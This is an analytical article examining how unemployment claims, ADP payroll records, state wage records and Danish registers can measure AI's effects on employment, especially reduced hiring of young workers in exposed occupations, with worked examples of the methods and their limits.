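In the San Francisco Bay Area, high-exposure claims rose by over 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. Hyman and colleagues consider this some of their strongest evidence because high-exposure claims in the two areas had not been diverging before the release. However, the average exposure score of Bay Area claims began rising several months before it. High-exposure claims also jumped in 2023 in professional services and information, two industries where technology firms are concentrated. They remained high in professional services, but UCLA CCPR's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tracker on AI and Job Loss* reports that claims in the information sector have since returned to earlier norms. Early displacement by AI would probably appear in the Bay Area, but so would a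 slump in technology hiring, so the location of claims does little to distinguish between them.

These comparisons have no margins of error. For each month, the researchers take the change in one group's claims since November 2022 and subtract the change in the other's. If high-exposure claims stood at 123% of their November 2022 level and low-exposure claims at 105%, the difference would be 18 points. Because each group has only one number per month, this calculation gives no way to estimate how much the difference would vary by chance. Hyman and colleagues therefore present it as accounting and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

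Updates since June have not changed the statewide picture. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) puts the seasonally adjusted three-month average of high-exposure claims at about 49,800 in October 2026, down 1.3% from September. On the Claude-based measure, it fell by 2.0%, to about 64,500. The September update shows why single months need cautious reading, since it reports a modest increase after seasonal adjustment but a 4.4% fall in the unadjusted average. In each update from July to October, the Lab judged the monthly change to be within the range of recent fluctuations.

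### Six layoffs as a test

A tracker may find no AI job displacement because it cannot detect it. To check for this, Hyman and colleagues examined six large employers that had publicly announced AI-driven mass layoffs, with cuts between March 2024 and April 2025. They chose cases in which company statements and press coverage made AI a plausible reason for the cuts. They took the planned dates from layoff notices and counted initial claims from those employers' workers in the ten weeks before and after.

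Before the layoffs, the six employers together had about 100 claims a week, which is consistent with ordinary turnover. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoff and stayed high in the following weeks. A disproportionate number came from workers in high-exposure occupations, as measured by Claude use. After subtracting ordinary turnover, the researchers estimate that roughly 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. Confidentiality rules prevent them from giving figures for individual employers.

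Most of these well-educated workers claimed the benefit of $450 a week, although it had been doubtful that people with good prospects would bother. They also filed quickly, and the occupation codes, though coarse, still placed many of them in the high-exposure group.

The test does not establish Hyman and colleagues' further conclusion that the tracker is sensitive enough to detect AI-driven job loss when it occurs. The researchers knew which employers to look at and when, but someone watching the statewide count would not. A layoff of 1,000 people would add about 580 claims over ten weeks to a high-exposure count of roughly 50,000 a month. The test also included no layoffs with causes other than AI. A software company that laid off the same people because it had lost a big customer would presumably produce the same spike in claims, with the same mix of occupations. The evidence that AI caused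 the six layoffs also comes largely from the employers, who may have preferred that explanation to a less flattering one.

The 58% may not apply to other kinds of job loss either. Mass layoffs come with advance notice and often with help from the state, so the workers affected probably know about benefits. Workers dismissed one at a time may file less often.

### People who never file

Some of the 42% who did not file within ten weeks found work quickly, and their absence from the data matters little to a government planning support. Others may need help but do not file because they do not know about the benefits, have given up looking for work, or are disqualified by their immigration status. Self-employed workers are also outside the system. If a company replaces a freelance translator with a language model, the translator loses income to AI, but there is no claim to record it.

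New graduates are also missing from the claims data, because they have no past earnings on which to base a claim. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in high-exposure claims among younger people, which did not surprise them. The tracker's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few of them to give stable figures. Yet Massenkoff and McCrory found a drop in hiring in this age group.

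Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas suggests how much this omission could matter. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations has declined mainly because fewer people move straight into a job from outside the workforce, as students do after graduating, and less because of layoffs. People who don't find that first job would not appear in the claims data even if they were reminded to file.

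It is less clear whether recent graduates are ending up unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly household survey to examine the summer of 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work and AI use was more widespread than in any earlier year. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this wider measure showed no significant increase in 2026 either. The tracker does not cover recent graduates, so it cannot show whether their unemployment has surged, but the household survey does cover them and has not found a surge.

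### Longer job searches and continuing claims

Initial claims also do not show what happens after someone files. Kaymak attributed the extra unemployment in exposed occupations, which was greatest among young workers, to longer job searches. This result is in tension with Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that the unemployment gap between exposed and unexposed workers had barely changed, though the two studies measure exposure differently. Kaymak's result also differs from the Dallas Fed's account, in which low job-finding rates among the unemployed were not the main problem for young workers.

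Other research also suggests that exposed workers are having trouble finding new jobs. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, scored occupations by how much their tasks overlap with the capabilities described in AI patents. The rates at which people left unemployment had moved together across exposure groups for years, but they have diverged since 2023, with job finding falling most among the most exposed. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the monthly chance of finding a job fell by 13 percentage points for people with very stable work histories, but by only 2 points for a group that is unemployed more often. In the 2008 recession, the declines were 19 and 10 points.

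AI exposure does not account for the whole slowdown. A companion article, *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), attributes about half of the national decline in job finding since mid-2023 to less-exposed workers. A general reluctance to hire would lengthen job searches in every occupation.

Continuing claims should register longer searches, because the number of people on benefits depends on how long they stay:

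people on benefits ≈ initial claims per week × average weeks on benefits

Suppose exposed occupations produce 10,000 initial claims a week and each claimant takes 12 weeks to find work. Continuing claims, the number of people on benefits, will be about 120,000 at any time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. Adding five weeks to the example raises continuing claims to 170,000, an increase of 42%, with no additional layoffs or initial claims. Nationally, initial claims fell and continuing claims rose in the release of 3 December 2026, according to Webindia123's *US initial jobless claims decline by 10,000 to 181,000; continuing claims rise* (2026), but one week of data is weak evidence.

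The limit on how long benefits last weakens this signal. In a state that pays for only 12 weeks, the same claimants would leave the count after 12 weeks whether or not they had found work, and the total would stay at 120,000. Nearly 40% of recipients nationally used up their benefits in the second quarter of 2026, and the share approached 50% in Florida and Kentucky, which have shortened their benefit periods. A fall in continuing claims can therefore mean that people are finding jobs or that their benefits have run out. Once benefits run out, only surveys can track them. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that in most age and education groups, people out of work for six months or longer make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic. Workers with degrees are still underrepresented among the long-term unemployed, but less than they used to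 be.

A better measure would follow each month's new claimants and record, by exposure group, how many are still on benefits ten weeks later and how many eventually exhaust them. California already holds each claimant's occupation, so it could probably calculate both. The figures would arrive at least ten weeks later than initial claims, and they would reflect how hard it is to find work rather than how many people lost jobs. For example, a claims adjuster who lost a job in an ordinary merger may search for months because insurers that use AI have stopped recruiting. The longer search would be evidence of reduced hiring, even though AI did not cause the original job loss.

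Other states could start with the monthly counts of benefit recipients that Frank and colleagues used to test exposure indices. Those counts group occupations too broadly to distinguish bookkeepers from receptionists, but they would show whether office workers' time on benefits was lengthening faster than construction workers'.

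## What payroll companies' records can show

When an employer stops hiring, nobody files a benefit claim, but its payroll company's records show the payroll shrinking. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's payroll records to follow millions of workers month by month up to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations.

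### From pay runs to exposure groups

Richardson and Decker (2026) report in *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report* that most ADP clients run their payroll weekly, every two weeks, twice a month or monthly. The files that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use give each worker's base pay, year of birth and, in most cases, job title, with an anonymous identifier for the employer. If the insurance clerk's pay stops in May, the researchers count a separation, whether the clerk quit or the insurer closed the office.

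When an employer switches to another payroll company, its whole staff disappears from ADP's files at once. To keep this from looking like job loss, Brynjolfsson and colleagues include only firms with earnings records in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which economists call a balanced panel. They keep only full-time workers under 70 at those firms, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month out of more than 26 million on ADP's payrolls. They also use a smaller panel of firms going back to January 2018 to examine trends before ChatGPT.

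ADP's researchers assign more than 7,000 standardised job titles to federal occupation codes. About 30% of workers have no title. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill each gap with the worker's most recent earlier code, or the next later one if there is no earlier code. They drop anyone they still cannot classify.

They consider their results largely insensitive to this step, but it changes some of the numbers. In June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations was at 88% of its November 2022 level. The figure was 92% without any gap-filling and 93% with gaps filled only from earlier codes. A likely reason is that later codes can add workers to the early months but not to the last one. This raises the starting count and makes the decline look steeper. It should do so in every group of occupations, so the gap between groups is probably more reliable than the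 size of the decline in any one group.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then rank the occupations by β, using GPT-4's labels, and divide them into quintiles. They compare employment in each quintile with its November 2022 level, separately for six age groups. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update that largely follows the same method, each quintile has the same number of occupations, but the most exposed contains 38.3% of the workers and the least exposed only 6.4%.

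### The 19% shortfall

Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and employment in the most exposed quintile of jobs rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed quintiles grew by about 10%.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have reached 110% of their starting level, but they reached only 89%:

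shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19

The number of these jobs fell by 11%, and the rest of the 19% shortfall comes from growth in the comparison group. Young people who move from one group to the other also count twice. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 workers, and 50 graduates who would have become bookkeepers become care workers instead. The groups then have 950 and 1,050 workers, a shortfall of 9.5%, although just as many young people have jobs as before.

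Some young workers have probably moved into less exposed jobs, because employment of the whole age group fell by only 1.9%. The two most exposed quintiles had 57% of the group's jobs in November 2022. Their decline reduced the group's employment by about six percentage points, and growth in the other three quintiles offset about four of those. This also makes the payroll results easier to reconcile with those of Fairlie and Wu, who found no surge in recent graduates' unemployment, since a graduate who settles for a less exposed job is not unemployed.

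People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the dashboard's 4.6 million workers in November 2022, or about 340,000. If 57% of them worked in the two most exposed quintiles, an 11% decline is roughly 20,000 jobs in three and a half years. Losses that small would hardly show up in total employment, and an analyst needs records on millions of people to find them.

In the most exposed quintile, young workers' employment fell by about 21% in the West but only 7% in the South. It fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the labour force, and fell least in the states that use it least. This fits an effect of AI, but states that use Claude heavily probably also have large technology industries, which have had other problems. A better test would be whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that cut junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot run it because the firms'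 identifiers are anonymous, so they cannot be matched to any outside record of AI adoption.

### Hiring, type of use and pay

For each age group and exposure quintile, Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided twelve-month totals of hires and separations by employment at the start of the period. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and levels of exposure. Among young people, the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed quintile as in the least exposed. The two quintiles diverged in hiring, which suggests reduced hiring rather than displacement.

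The separation rate combines quits with layoffs, which weakens the evidence against displacement. People quit less when few employers are hiring, so layoffs could rise while total separations fall. If annual quits dropped from 30 per 100 workers to 22 and layoffs rose from 5 to 9, separations would still fall from 35 to 31. The claims data from California don't rule this out, since layoffs of graduates in exposed jobs may have increased there.

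A hiring slowdown caused by something other than AI would also affect young workers first. About nine in ten people aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so employers must recruit constantly to keep the number of workers in this age group steady. Exposed occupations are particularly vulnerable to a slowdown because they more often require a degree and more of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at jobs that do not require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, where hiring patterns differ less between exposed and unexposed occupations. They found a similar divergence in both.

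They also used Anthropic's data to test whether it matters how people use AI, estimating separate effects for automating use, complementary use (which Anthropic calls augmenting) and total use. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about ten percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automating use. The estimate shrank steadily with age and was close to zero for workers over 50. Complementary use made no significant difference for young workers and was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

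Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment. It is what one would expect if AI were taking over routine junior work. But the classification is based on what Claude's users ask for, and those users may not be the employers who do the hiring. The two groups ranked lowest for complementary use also have almost no Claude traffic, so comparing the groups partly reflects how much people use AI, not just how they use it.

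Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay trends between exposed and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but the slower growth was not limited to young workers. Starting pay for young new hires had no clear relationship with exposure.

Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so employers could have cut pay without the researchers seeing it. An average for each quintile also misses the loss when someone ends up in a worse-paid line of work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, finds initial earnings 13% lower for graduates of the most exposed degree courses, partly because some end up in worse-paid lines of work.

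### How the headline went from 13% to 19%

The study's headline figure has risen with each major version, but the researchers changed the measure along the way.

| Version | Data up to | Headline | How the researchers calculated it | Newer measure at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression with controls for each firm | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Regression with controls for each firm | Not given |
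| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Ratio of the two growth figures | 19% |

The regression behind the earlier headline figures, including the 16% that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in November, compared employment across exposure quintiles within the same firm. If a company froze all recruitment because its sales were falling, the freeze affected every quintile and so did not change the estimate. The ratio does not adjust for such company-wide effects, so it would show a shortfall if exposed young people happened to work for companies that were doing badly.

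Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the ratio because it involves no modelling. It still depends on choices such as comparing the top two quintiles with the bottom three and starting in November 2022. Measured by the ratio, the shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months. About four of the six points between the first headline figure and the latest therefore come from a wider gap, and two from the change of measure.

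The older method gives less consistent results when applied to newer data. Under the August 2025 sample rules, the estimated decline for the most exposed quintile is 5.3 log points (about 5%), down from 11.7 in the original version, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for the next most exposed quintile is 12.8, up from 10.5, and is still significant. Between versions, the researchers improved the matching of occupation codes and began filling in missing ones, which affected the regression more than the raw comparison. With looser sample rules, the declines in both quintiles are significant.

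Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* and acknowledge that the firm-level estimates have become more sensitive to such choices. They also acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, though controls for interest rates and remote work make little difference. I would go further and say that, for the most exposed occupations, the evidence that the gap arises inside individual firms is weaker than it was in 2025, even though the headline estimate is higher.

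### How well ADP's sample represents the country

ADP's clients are larger than the typical American employer, and very few in the panel have under ten staff. Manufacturing and wholesale firms are overrepresented, while shops, hotels and restaurants are underrepresented. The sample also has more workers in highly exposed occupations than national surveys do.

Restricting the panel to firms that stayed with ADP throughout makes it even less typical. Total employment at these firms grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, compared with 2.8% for private employment in the official figures. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, employment fell by 3.7%, no doubt partly because clients had switched payroll companies.

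A balanced panel can also miss displacement completely. Suppose ten call-centre companies employ 100 young workers each. Two close because AI has taken their business, and the other eight keep all their staff. A fifth of the jobs have gone, but the panel shows no change because it leaves out the closed companies, including their past employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence when they included firms that entered or left the data, which suggests that closures have not distorted the result much so far. Closures might distort it more if AI began to put large numbers of companies out of business.

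A national survey is the obvious check on ADP's data, but the monthly household survey is too small. In any month it includes between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and its employment estimates for single occupations often jump by 20% or more from one month to the next. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used the American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey with results available up to 2024. They compared employment growth between 2022 and 2024 for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed quintiles. Growth in the most exposed quintile was 13.2 percentage points lower than in the least exposed quintile in ADP's sample, and 2.2 points lower in the survey.

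Chance cannot explain the disagreement. The survey's margin of error runs from 5.5 points lower to 1.1 points higher, well short of 13.2. Nor does it help to limit the survey to full-time employees, as in ADP's sample, which changes the gap to 1.9 points. The two sources differ most in particular industries:

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, survey | Gap in ADP (percentage points) | Gap in survey (percentage points) |
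|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services, information and finance | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| All sectors | 100% | 100% | −13.2 | −1.9 |

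The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where many exposed office jobs are, but show opposite patterns in education, health and public administration. ADP's heavier concentration in office industries explains only a little of the total difference. By a rough calculation, weighting ADP's sector gaps by the survey's industry shares would reduce the average gap from about 13 points to 11.

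The survey has problems too. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the 2024 responses after revising its immigration estimates, and it advises against comparing totals across years. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights, the gap grew from 2.2 points to 4.7, still far below ADP's figure. The researchers also suggest that young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may have found work at firms outside the sample, such as start-ups. If so, the payroll figures are accurate for those clients but overstate the national loss.

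There is good evidence of a gap in office industries, and Census Bureau administrative data show a similar pattern by age and industry. But the 19% figure applies to a set of large, surviving firms, so multiplying it by the number of young Americans in exposed occupations would overstate the national shortfall, perhaps several times over.

### The Canaries Dashboard

Since June 2026, the Stanford lab and ADP's research arm have updated the main results every month. At launch, the data ran to April and covered 25,000 firms. The panel always spans the latest five years, so the set of firms changes slightly with each update, which can alter past figures.

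Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month in a row of year-on-year decline. Employment in the least exposed jobs was flat for this age group. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment fell 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose 1.8% in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment in highly exposed jobs grew 0.1%.

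A month earlier, ADP Research had put the decline for the youngest group at 4.3%. A single improvement from 4.3% to 3% is weak evidence of a recovery, because the panel also changes each month.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updated the dashboard again on 21 October 2026, with separate figures for men and women aged 22 to 25:

| | Most exposed quintile, yearly since November 2022 | Most exposed quintile, past year | Least exposed quintile, yearly since November 2022 | Least exposed quintile, past year |
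|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −4.5% | −5.4% | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men | −2.5% | −3.1% | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Job losses in the most exposed quintile have become slightly faster for both men and women, but the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles is growing no faster than before. Looking only at the most exposed quintile could therefore make displacement by AI seem to be speeding up. Young women have also been losing ground in the least exposed jobs, so the gap for them widened by 1.8 points in the past year, compared with 5.8 points a year since 2022. For men, it widened by 4.2 points, compared with 5.2. These numbers are probably noisy because the least exposed quintile is small, but they fit with the study's own ratio, which took 32 months to reach 15% and another 11 to reach 19%.

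The dashboard's figures are correlations. ADP promotes it as replacing guesswork about AI's impact with data, but the lab states that it does not measure a causal link. The run of declines began in October 2023. According to the lab, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024 once the researchers apply their broadest controls, and the earlier declines probably had other causes. A government that had treated the first decline as a warning about AI would have been responding at least partly to a false alarm. Even so, the results are reaching legislators. A California state senator's website carries slides by Chandar (2026), *AI and Labor Market Trends*, which present the findings as correlations, not causal effects.

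### Relying on a private company

ADP can stop sharing its data whenever it likes, as it did with the Federal Reserve in 2025. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to ADP's chief executive (2025), the Fed had received weekly figures since at least 2018, covering about a fifth of private-sector workers with a one-week delay. ADP cut off access some time after Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, mentioned the data in a speech on 28 August 2025. The loss became public in October, during a government shutdown that had halted the official jobs report. Warren's letter cites press reports that the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, had urgently asked ADP to reverse the decision.

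ADP has not given a reason for the suspension. CPA Practice Advisor's *ADP Rolls Out Weekly U.S. Payrolls After Halting Data to Fed* reports that the company soon began publishing its own weekly national estimate, but that its chief economist, Nela Richardson, declined to explain the decision. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) suggests that someone at ADP may have feared for its relationships with clients. That concern would be reasonable, because ADP earns its money from employers, who may not want their payroll company to help publicise who is cutting junior jobs.

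The Stanford study depends on the same goodwill. ADP supplies the data, supports the lab as a corporate affiliate and funds an unrelated project there. It can review the paper before publication to prevent disclosure of confidential information. These ties are not evidence that ADP influenced the findings, which are unflattering to its clients. But outsiders cannot obtain the worker records they would need to repeat the analysis. They can download the monthly results by occupation and ask for the code, which lets them check the arithmetic but not the sample or the missing job titles.

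Other private data series offer a limited backup. The payroll company Paychex, the job site Indeed and the data firm Revelio Labs all publish labour market data. GlobeSt's *Private Job Reports Take the Lead as Federal Data Stalls* (2026) notes that these sources all draw on their own users or clients, not on a sample designed to represent the country. ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026) describes a study in which data from ADP, the investment company Vanguard and the JPMorganChase Institute helped to predict the official payroll figures. This is good evidence that private records can track total employment, but the study did not test whether they can measure a gap between young bookkeepers and young care workers.

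Estimating the national total accurately from payroll records also depends on government data. For its national employment report, ADP weights its records to match the official quarterly census by industry, state and employer size, and corrects for its clients growing faster than other employers. The Canaries Dashboard does neither, although the lab plans to reweight a later version. If official statistics deteriorated, the private figures would lose the benchmark that makes them representative.

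The shutdown is also an argument for private data, because ADP's payroll records kept accumulating while the official jobs report was on hold. A government could reasonably use the dashboard to decide where to look more closely, for example by checking whether unemployment claims from an occupation were also rising. Tying retraining money or longer benefits to the dashboard's figures would be riskier, because ADP could stop publishing them for business reasons, whereas employers must file wage records with the state.

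## What tax and wage records held by governments can show

The wage records that American employers file with their states show that young people's employment has fallen in AI-exposed industries, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. But the records take months to become usable, and in most states they omit occupation. Denmark's register is monthly and includes occupation, and two research teams have linked it to surveys of AI use. One found almost no effect on employment, while the other found a substantial decline at small firms.

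### From the employer to the published figures

After each quarter, employers send their state's unemployment insurance office each employee's name, Social Security number and total pay. The state uses these records to calculate each employer's unemployment tax and to check whether people who later claim benefits earned enough to qualify. State unemployment insurance laws cover about 96% of civilian wage and salary workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Records Program*. They do not cover the self-employed, federal and railroad workers, most elected officials, or some employees of farms, colleges and small nonprofits.

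The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects these wage records from participating states, and receives preliminary data about six months after the quarter and final data after about nine. The Census Bureau's Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) programme has a somewhat shorter lag of four to six months. It links the wage records to Social Security records, which supply some demographic details, including age. This makes it possible to count workers aged 22 to 24 even when the wage records don't include age.

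The Census Bureau publishes totals from these linked files as the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. Its *National QWI (NQWI) Data* contains 32 of these indicators, including employment, hires, separations and average earnings, for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Anyone can download the tables, but the worker-level files are confidential.

The Census Bureau infers hires and separations from wage records, which do not list them directly. It infers a hire when a worker has pay from an employer in one quarter but had none from that employer in the quarter before. It infers a separation when the pay stops, which it can see only once the next quarter's reports are in. Separation figures therefore come out a quarter later than hiring figures, which delays the detection of displacement.

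Severance pay can delay the signal further, because it counts as wages and most states assign pay to the quarter in which the employer paid it. Suppose the insurance company whose office closed on 1 May gives its clerk three monthly severance payments, ending in July. The clerk then has wages in the July–September report, and the job appears to end a quarter later than it did. The missing hours also make a clerk who worked full-time in April and then left look the same in the April–June report as one who worked a third of full-time hours all quarter.

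Federal tax filings cover some people whom wage records miss. Businesses report payments to independent contractors on 1099 forms, so the forms would show a drop in income for a freelance translator who lost clients to a language model. But Beech estimates that tax data takes one to two years to become ready for research, which is too long for an early warning.

### The missing occupation

Some states ask employers to report more than pay. Alaska has collected occupation codes and work locations since the 1980s. South Carolina requires occupation codes and hours, and Virginia has passed a law to collect job titles, pay rates and work locations, according to the Education Commission of the States' *Education and Workforce Benefits of Enhanced Wage Records*. Washington collects hours. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *The Case for Enhanced Wage Records* also lists Connecticut, Louisiana,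 North Carolina and Wyoming among the states with additional fields.

A national study of wage records cannot yet use these fields, because not all states collect them. Some states collect standard occupation codes and others collect job titles, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not consider the results comparable. The entries can also be wrong. Officials told Evermore and Raderman (*The case for enhanced wage records*, 2026) that some businesses put every employee under one code, as when a hospital lists its nurses and cleaners as doctors. An analyst using that hospital's records could not identify the cleaners to compare them with other workers. Evermore and Raderman want all states to collect these fields.

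Researchers usually get around this by giving each industry the average score of its occupations, much as California's tracker does for its broad headings. Everyone in an industry then gets the same score, so cleaners in a high-scoring industry count as highly exposed, and an accountant at a construction company is scored as a construction worker.

An industry score also makes it easy to mistake a slump in one industry for an effect of AI. When technology companies cut back, their receptionists and caretakers count toward the apparent effect along with their programmers.

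### Fewer hires of young workers

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applied this approach to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. It compared industry-state cells, such as insurance in Connecticut or restaurants in Ohio. In the most exposed fifth of cells, regression-adjusted employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It stayed stable in less exposed industries.

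A fall in hires, which began immediately after the release and persisted, was the main cause. Earnings growth for young workers in the most exposed industries slowed slightly compared with other industries. A few sectors make up most of the most exposed fifth, so a slump in technology could have produced much of this result. But Tucker found that within most sectors, higher exposure went with fewer hires and lower employment among young workers, which makes a slump in one industry a less convincing explanation.

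The result supports the finding from ADP's payroll files, although the 12% and ADP's 19% estimate different quantities. Tucker's data lack information on occupations but include small employers and firms that opened or closed, which the ADP panel leaves out.

The speed of the fall in hiring is harder to interpret, because few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a quarter or two of its release. Employers may have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work later, or something else that happened at about the same time may have reduced hiring. Tucker also compared the gap between young and older workers in exposed industries with the same gap elsewhere, and found some evidence that employment, hiring and separations began to shift around the start of the pandemic. Remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations are possible reasons,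 and monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative employment decline.

Yet these slower changes don't easily explain a sudden drop. When ChatGPT was released, hiring of young people fell abruptly compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries, both for replacing workers who had left and for filling new jobs at growing employers.

### Why the hiring rate recovered

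By early 2025, the rate at which exposed industries hired young workers had largely returned to its earlier level. This sounds like the end of the problem, but employment had not recovered. The hiring rate is a ratio:

hiring rate = hires ÷ employment

The hiring rate, which is hires divided by employment, can rise because employers hire more people or because they employ fewer. Suppose an industry has 1,000 young workers, a fifth of whom leave every quarter, and employers replace all 200. If employers then cut hiring to 170 a quarter and keep it there, the rate drops from 20% to 17%, then climbs back toward 20% as employment shrinks toward 850.

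| Quarter | Employment at start | Hires | Leavers | Hiring rate | Employment at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 20.0% | 1,000 |
| 1st | 1,000 | 170 | 200 | 17.0% | 970 |
| 5th | 911 | 170 | 182 | 18.7% | 899 |
| 10th | 870 | 170 | 174 | 19.5% | 866 |

After ten quarters, the hiring rate is nearly back to 20%, but employers are still hiring 30 fewer people a quarter and employment is 13% lower. Employment eventually settles at 850, where 170 hires a quarter replace the fifth of workers who leave. Tucker attributes the recovery in the actual hiring rate to the same kind of fall in employment. A government that tracked only the rate would have concluded in 2025 that young people's prospects were back to normal.

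Employers in the example cut hiring only once, in the first quarter, but employment kept falling for years. A longer run of monthly declines, like the one in the ADP data, is therefore not in itself evidence that AI's effect is growing. An analyst would have to look at the number of hires to tell whether it is.

### Following graduates instead of jobs

When records don't list occupations, researchers can also use people's degree subjects. For *Graduating into Disruption*, Tucker and two colleagues linked college records to wage records and scored each subject's exposure by the occupations its graduates had typically entered. They divided the subjects into ten groups by score and compared successive graduating classes.

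In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) reports that among graduates in the most exposed group, the share with any recorded job in the quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points. Of those who did find work, more went into shops, restaurants and hotels, and fewer into information and professional services. The gaps between these graduates and others narrowed with time since graduation, and recent classes changed jobs more often, which suggests that some people took a poor first job and then found a better one. Employment and earnings had not fully recovered by the end of the study.

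This design avoids counting people twice when they move between groups, because an accounting graduate who takes a job in a café is still counted as an accounting graduate, with lower pay. But the records can't distinguish unemployed graduates from those who are in graduate school, freelancing or working for the federal government, so the five points may not all reflect unemployment.

As evidence about AI, the study has the same timing problem as Tucker's. Earnings in the most exposed group had already weakened before ChatGPT, as Hill points out, and then fell substantially further. The study also doesn't independently confirm Tucker's paper, since both use the same kind of wage records and share an author.

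### Denmark's register and the near-zero result

Danish tax authorities compile a monthly register of every employee job in the country. It goes back to 2008 and includes earnings, hours, industry and occupation. The register has nearly everything that American wage records lack, but it doesn't record whether workers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers about this for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

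Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 occupations that are highly exposed to chatbots, including office clerks, software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers. They randomly selected workplaces in each occupation and invited all the relevant workers through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. They sent 115,000 invitations in late 2023 and another 115,000 in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. The second round covered 7,000 workplaces. Because the invitations went to people identified in the register, they could match every answer to the person's monthly pay and hours.

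They then used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in non-users' outcomes since November 2022 from the change for AI users in the same occupation. This matters because the two groups already differed before ChatGPT. AI users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, and that entire gap existed before ChatGPT.

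The estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were close to zero two years after ChatGPT's release, with confidence intervals that excluded average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a statistically significant effect, although the estimates for single occupations were less precise.

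These results for individual workers provide little evidence about displacement, because everyone in the 2024 sample still had a job in one of the 11 occupations that June. A journalist who lost a job to AI in 2023 and was still out of work would not have received an invitation. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workplaces is more relevant because it uses the register to track everyone who worked at them before ChatGPT, including people who later left.

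About 43% of employers encouraged their staff to use chatbots. Total hours at those workplaces stayed within 2% of the trend elsewhere, and workers who had been there before ChatGPT did not lose hours compared with their counterparts at other workplaces. Employment of young people had fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, as in the United States, but the workplaces that encouraged AI use did not account for the decline. Young workers' share of employment at those workplaces did not change noticeably, and the confidence interval excluded a change of more than a third of a percentage point.

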